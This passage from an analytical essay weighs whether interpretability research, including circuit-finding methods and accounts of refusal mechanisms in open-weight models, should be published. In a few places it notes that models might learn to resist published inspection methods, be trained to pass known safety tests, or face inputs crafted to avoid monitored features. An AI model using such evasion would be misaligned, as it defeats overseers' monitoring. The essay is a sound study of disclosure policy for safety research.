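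Hobbhahn's main reason is that safety researchers can act immediately on what a good tool shows them, for example by switching off a dangerous model, whereas a developer who learns the same thing still has to turn it into an improvement. Developers can also make progress without understanding how a model works, by trying changes and measuring the results, but he doubts that anyone can be confident a model is safe without understanding it in detail. Interpretability tools also work on both weak and strong models, and people can use them during training, before a model is released.

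Hobbhahn makes an exception for research that explains one specific phenomenon very well, which he thinks may have almost no defender's advantage. His example was Nanda's work on modular addition. It might help people understand why networks begin to generalise, and someone might then change training so that networks generalise sooner. Nanda replied that studies of toy models worried him least, and Hobbhahn agreed that publishing the work had been right.

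In 2022 Hobbhahn thought general methods were safer than specific findings, and in 2023 he and Chan thought basic insights were the riskiest. These views are compatible if one separates tools from theories. A program that can inspect any network is general but doesn't tell anyone how to build a better one, while a theory of superposition might. Neither ranking deals with misuse, for which the order can be quite different. "One more circuit" is very low risk on Hobbhahn and Chan's scale, but the circuit could be the one that makes a model refuse to help with a weapon.

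Another commenter pointed out that future AI systems will probably learn from text on the internet, including descriptions of how people plan to inspect them. Barez and colleagues similarly worry that capable models might learn to store information in ways that resist published methods. Hobbhahn and Chan add that companies might train their models to pass any safety test they know about. These are reasons to keep some tests private even if every human reader means well.

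Hobbhahn borrowed the idea of a defender's advantage from conversations with biosecurity researchers. Some scientists have made viruses more dangerous to prepare for them. This work is certain to produce a dangerous virus but may not produce a vaccine, and an attacker may be able to modify the virus so that the vaccine fails. Developing a vaccine against a whole family of viruses is safer because nobody has to create a new virus. He thinks general interpretability tools are more like that vaccine, since researchers don't need to build a more capable model to use them.

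For open-weight models, the comparison with biology fails in an important way. A vaccine protects the potential victim whatever the attacker does, but a safeguard such as refusal is part of the model, so an attacker who has downloaded the model also controls the safeguard. The developer can strengthen refusal in the next version, but nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. Altering a model is also easier than making a pathogen, which takes a laboratory, materials and practical skill. Biology is more dangerous in another respect, because a virus spreads on its own, while a model without safeguards does harm mainly when somebody uses it.

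### Who gains from disclosure

Other fields have argued about publishing dangerous knowledge for much longer. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) drew on several of them to build a general theory in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. The theory covers only whether publishing a piece of research increases or reduces deliberate misuse. It leaves out the other benefits of open science, so it can't settle on its own whether to publish.

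How much attackers gain from published research depends on whether they can use it and whether they would have discovered it themselves or learned it from each other anyway. Those who gain most are therefore skilled enough to apply the research but not to have done it.

Suppose 1,000 people would like to misuse a model. A hundred of them could find its weakness themselves, and 700 could not make use of a research paper. Publishing the paper helps the other 200. If the paper comes with a program that anyone can run, it helps all 900 who could not find the weakness themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe make the same point about what AI researchers release. An original idea is most useful to people who are almost skilled enough to have had it, code to people with less skill, and trained weights to people who can't afford the computing power.

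They reject the common excuse that somebody else would soon publish the same thing, or that a paper adds only a little to what is already public. Every researcher in a field could say this, and if they all did, the field would release everything. They suggest asking instead what one would want the whole field to decide. This seems right when the excuse is that somebody else would soon publish, but it is less convincing when the knowledge is already public, because no policy can withdraw it.

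Defenders gain if they didn't already know about the problem and can do something about it. This requires a solution to exist, people to work on it, and some way of getting it to everyone who needs it. Fields differ greatly in this respect:

| What someone publishes | Available defence | How the defence reaches people |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | A patch, often within weeks | Often by automatic update |
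| How to make a virus | A vaccine for some viruses, none for others such as HIV | Person by person |
| How to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Locks that don't use a master key | By hand, in every building |
| How to enrich uranium | Nothing adequate | – |

In the last case, the knowledge itself favours attackers, since the design of a centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

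Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper because AI researchers were borrowing arguments from computer security, the field in which publishing helps defenders most. They thought many misuses of AI would be harder to fix. For example, criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Some defenders were also large technology companies, which had less to learn from publications because they could probably have made the same discoveries themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases.

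They also doubted that detection would solve the problem. A team at the University of Washington had built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to help people detect such text. When the team discarded the articles that its detector caught, the rest were harder to detect. An attacker who had the detector could do the same, which is a reason not to release it. Barez and colleagues describe an equivalent risk in interpretability. If attackers know which of a model's features a developer monitors, they can look for inputs that don't activate those features.

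The argument about social weaknesses applies less well to interpretability, because interpretability exposes weaknesses in software. Whether anyone can patch them depends mainly on who has the weights. The developer of a closed model can change it for every user at once. An open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded is more like the locks, because each owner would have to replace their own copy, and an attacker has no reason to do so.

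### What researchers do now

Barez and colleagues recommend responsible disclosure. They want researchers to weigh the harm that publishing a detailed analysis of a safety mechanism could do, and to withhold the analysis when that is warranted. They also say that someone who discovers how a deployed model fails should work with its developer to fix the problem before publishing the details. But they oppose restricting interpretability research itself on dual-use grounds, because openness lets other people repeat experiments and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden.

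*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, offers some evidence for the value of this scrutiny. It describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods whose results could not be compared. If the first two teams had kept their work private, each might have gone on relying on a partial explanation. Barez co-wrote both publications, so they are not entirely independent endorsements of openness.

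Authors make most decisions about whether to publish. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has them complete a checklist that includes questions about harmful uses and about safeguards for risky models and data. Many papers also contain an impact statement. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, for example, has one that compares its method with simpler attacks. Such statements make authors consider misuse, but the authors are judging work they want to publish. The statements also often come too late to keep anything private, since many researchers post a preprint before a conference has reviewed it.

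Staged release gives the developer more control. When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it held back the weights of the larger versions for several months because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake text. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that withholding the weights was pointless. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that less capable attackers also matter. Many people who could have used the finished model could not have rebuilt it.

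Staged release works better for model weights than for ideas, because a developer can withhold the weights while describing what the model does. An interpretability finding may fit into a sentence, and publishing that sentence may leave little to withhold except code and exact measurements.

The practice of giving developers notice before publication also comes from computer security, where a researcher tells the software's maker before the public so that the maker has time to write a patch. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, pointed out that this delay often lasts only about a month. Even a longer delay would not be enough for a model that people have already downloaded, because the developer cannot patch their copies.

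### Publishing a general method for finding circuits

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents ACC++, a new method for finding circuits in any transformer. It explains why an attention head attends to a particular word. It splits the head's attention to that word into contributions from earlier parts of the network, then removes the largest ones until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions become connections in the circuit, and the method repeats the process for the parts they came from. It needs only one run of the model. In Gemma-2-2B, its circuits for choosing between two names had 215 connections on average, compared with 7,086 for the method it improves on.

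Other methods for finding circuits are already public. Shevlane and Dafoe would not accept this as a reason to publish another, so the team should ask whether the field ought to publish such methods at all.

An attacker would gain little directly from ACC++. They would still have to interpret the circuit and work out how to exploit it. Further training would be simpler, and it doesn't depend on published interpretability research. This could change if language models take over the analysis, as Claude did when it found the copying heads in a small model.

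Safety researchers could use the method immediately, without waiting for a patch, but it is less certain how much they would learn from it. The team had a language model describe the signals that pass between parts of the network, then tested whether each description fitted. It did for 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 Small but only 31 per cent in Gemma-2-2B, the largest of the three models. If this trend continues, both safety researchers and attackers will learn less from the method in the larger models that matter most.

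The remaining risk is capability spillover, since a developer might use the circuits to find out why a model fails and then fix it (the third of Hobbhahn and Chan's routes). Nobody can estimate this effect well, but it would take further work by the developer, and researchers need many people to test the method and find its errors. The team should therefore publish both the paper and the code. The case for Soares's private network would be much stronger if a method worked reliably on the most capable models and its results suggested better ways to build them.

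### Publishing a detailed account of one safety mechanism

Suppose a researcher has found exactly which parts of a popular open-weight model make it refuse to help with weapons, and how to disable them. A published account of this would be close to a set of instructions, because anyone with the weights could use it directly. It would give a new ability to people who can follow instructions or run a program but can't organise the further training that skilled attackers already use.

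Publishing the account without code would probably only delay misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that a paper without code often leads others to make its results easier to use. This happened with the refusal finding, but the main tool took more than a year to appear, and a delay like that gives developers time to prepare their next models.

Developers could use the account to protect new models but not existing copies, so the closest parallel is a flaw in master-key locks. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to make a master key from an ordinary key, and wrote that the only simple and completely effective countermeasure was to stop using master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He was following the customs of computer security, where publishing a flaw usually leads to a quick repair, which is not the case in locksmithing.

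The researcher could reasonably tell the developer first and then publish the general result, that refusal in this model is fragile, along with a comparison against further training. The researcher could share the exact locations and the code with a few people who can check the work, and withhold them from everyone else until developers have a defence they can build into new models. However, most readers would then have to trust the result without being able to repeat it. Withholding the details is also harder to justify if they are easy to work out from the general result.

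How much a researcher withholds should depend on the possible harm. They may as well publish everything about a mechanism that only stops a model from swearing, but even the general result could be dangerous if the mechanism is the only thing preventing a model from giving useful help with a biological weapon. A developer's reliance on such a mechanism is a bigger problem than the publication, though, because someone else may find the same weakness and not disclose it. Barez and colleagues advise developers to use several independent safeguards and to test them against attackers who know exactly how they work.

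The decision would be easier if the mechanism belonged to a closed model. Attackers could still use a published description of it to write prompts that avoid the safeguard, so the researcher should warn the developer before publishing. The developer could then repair the model for every user at once, and after a short delay the researcher could publish the full details, as people do with flaws in ordinary software.
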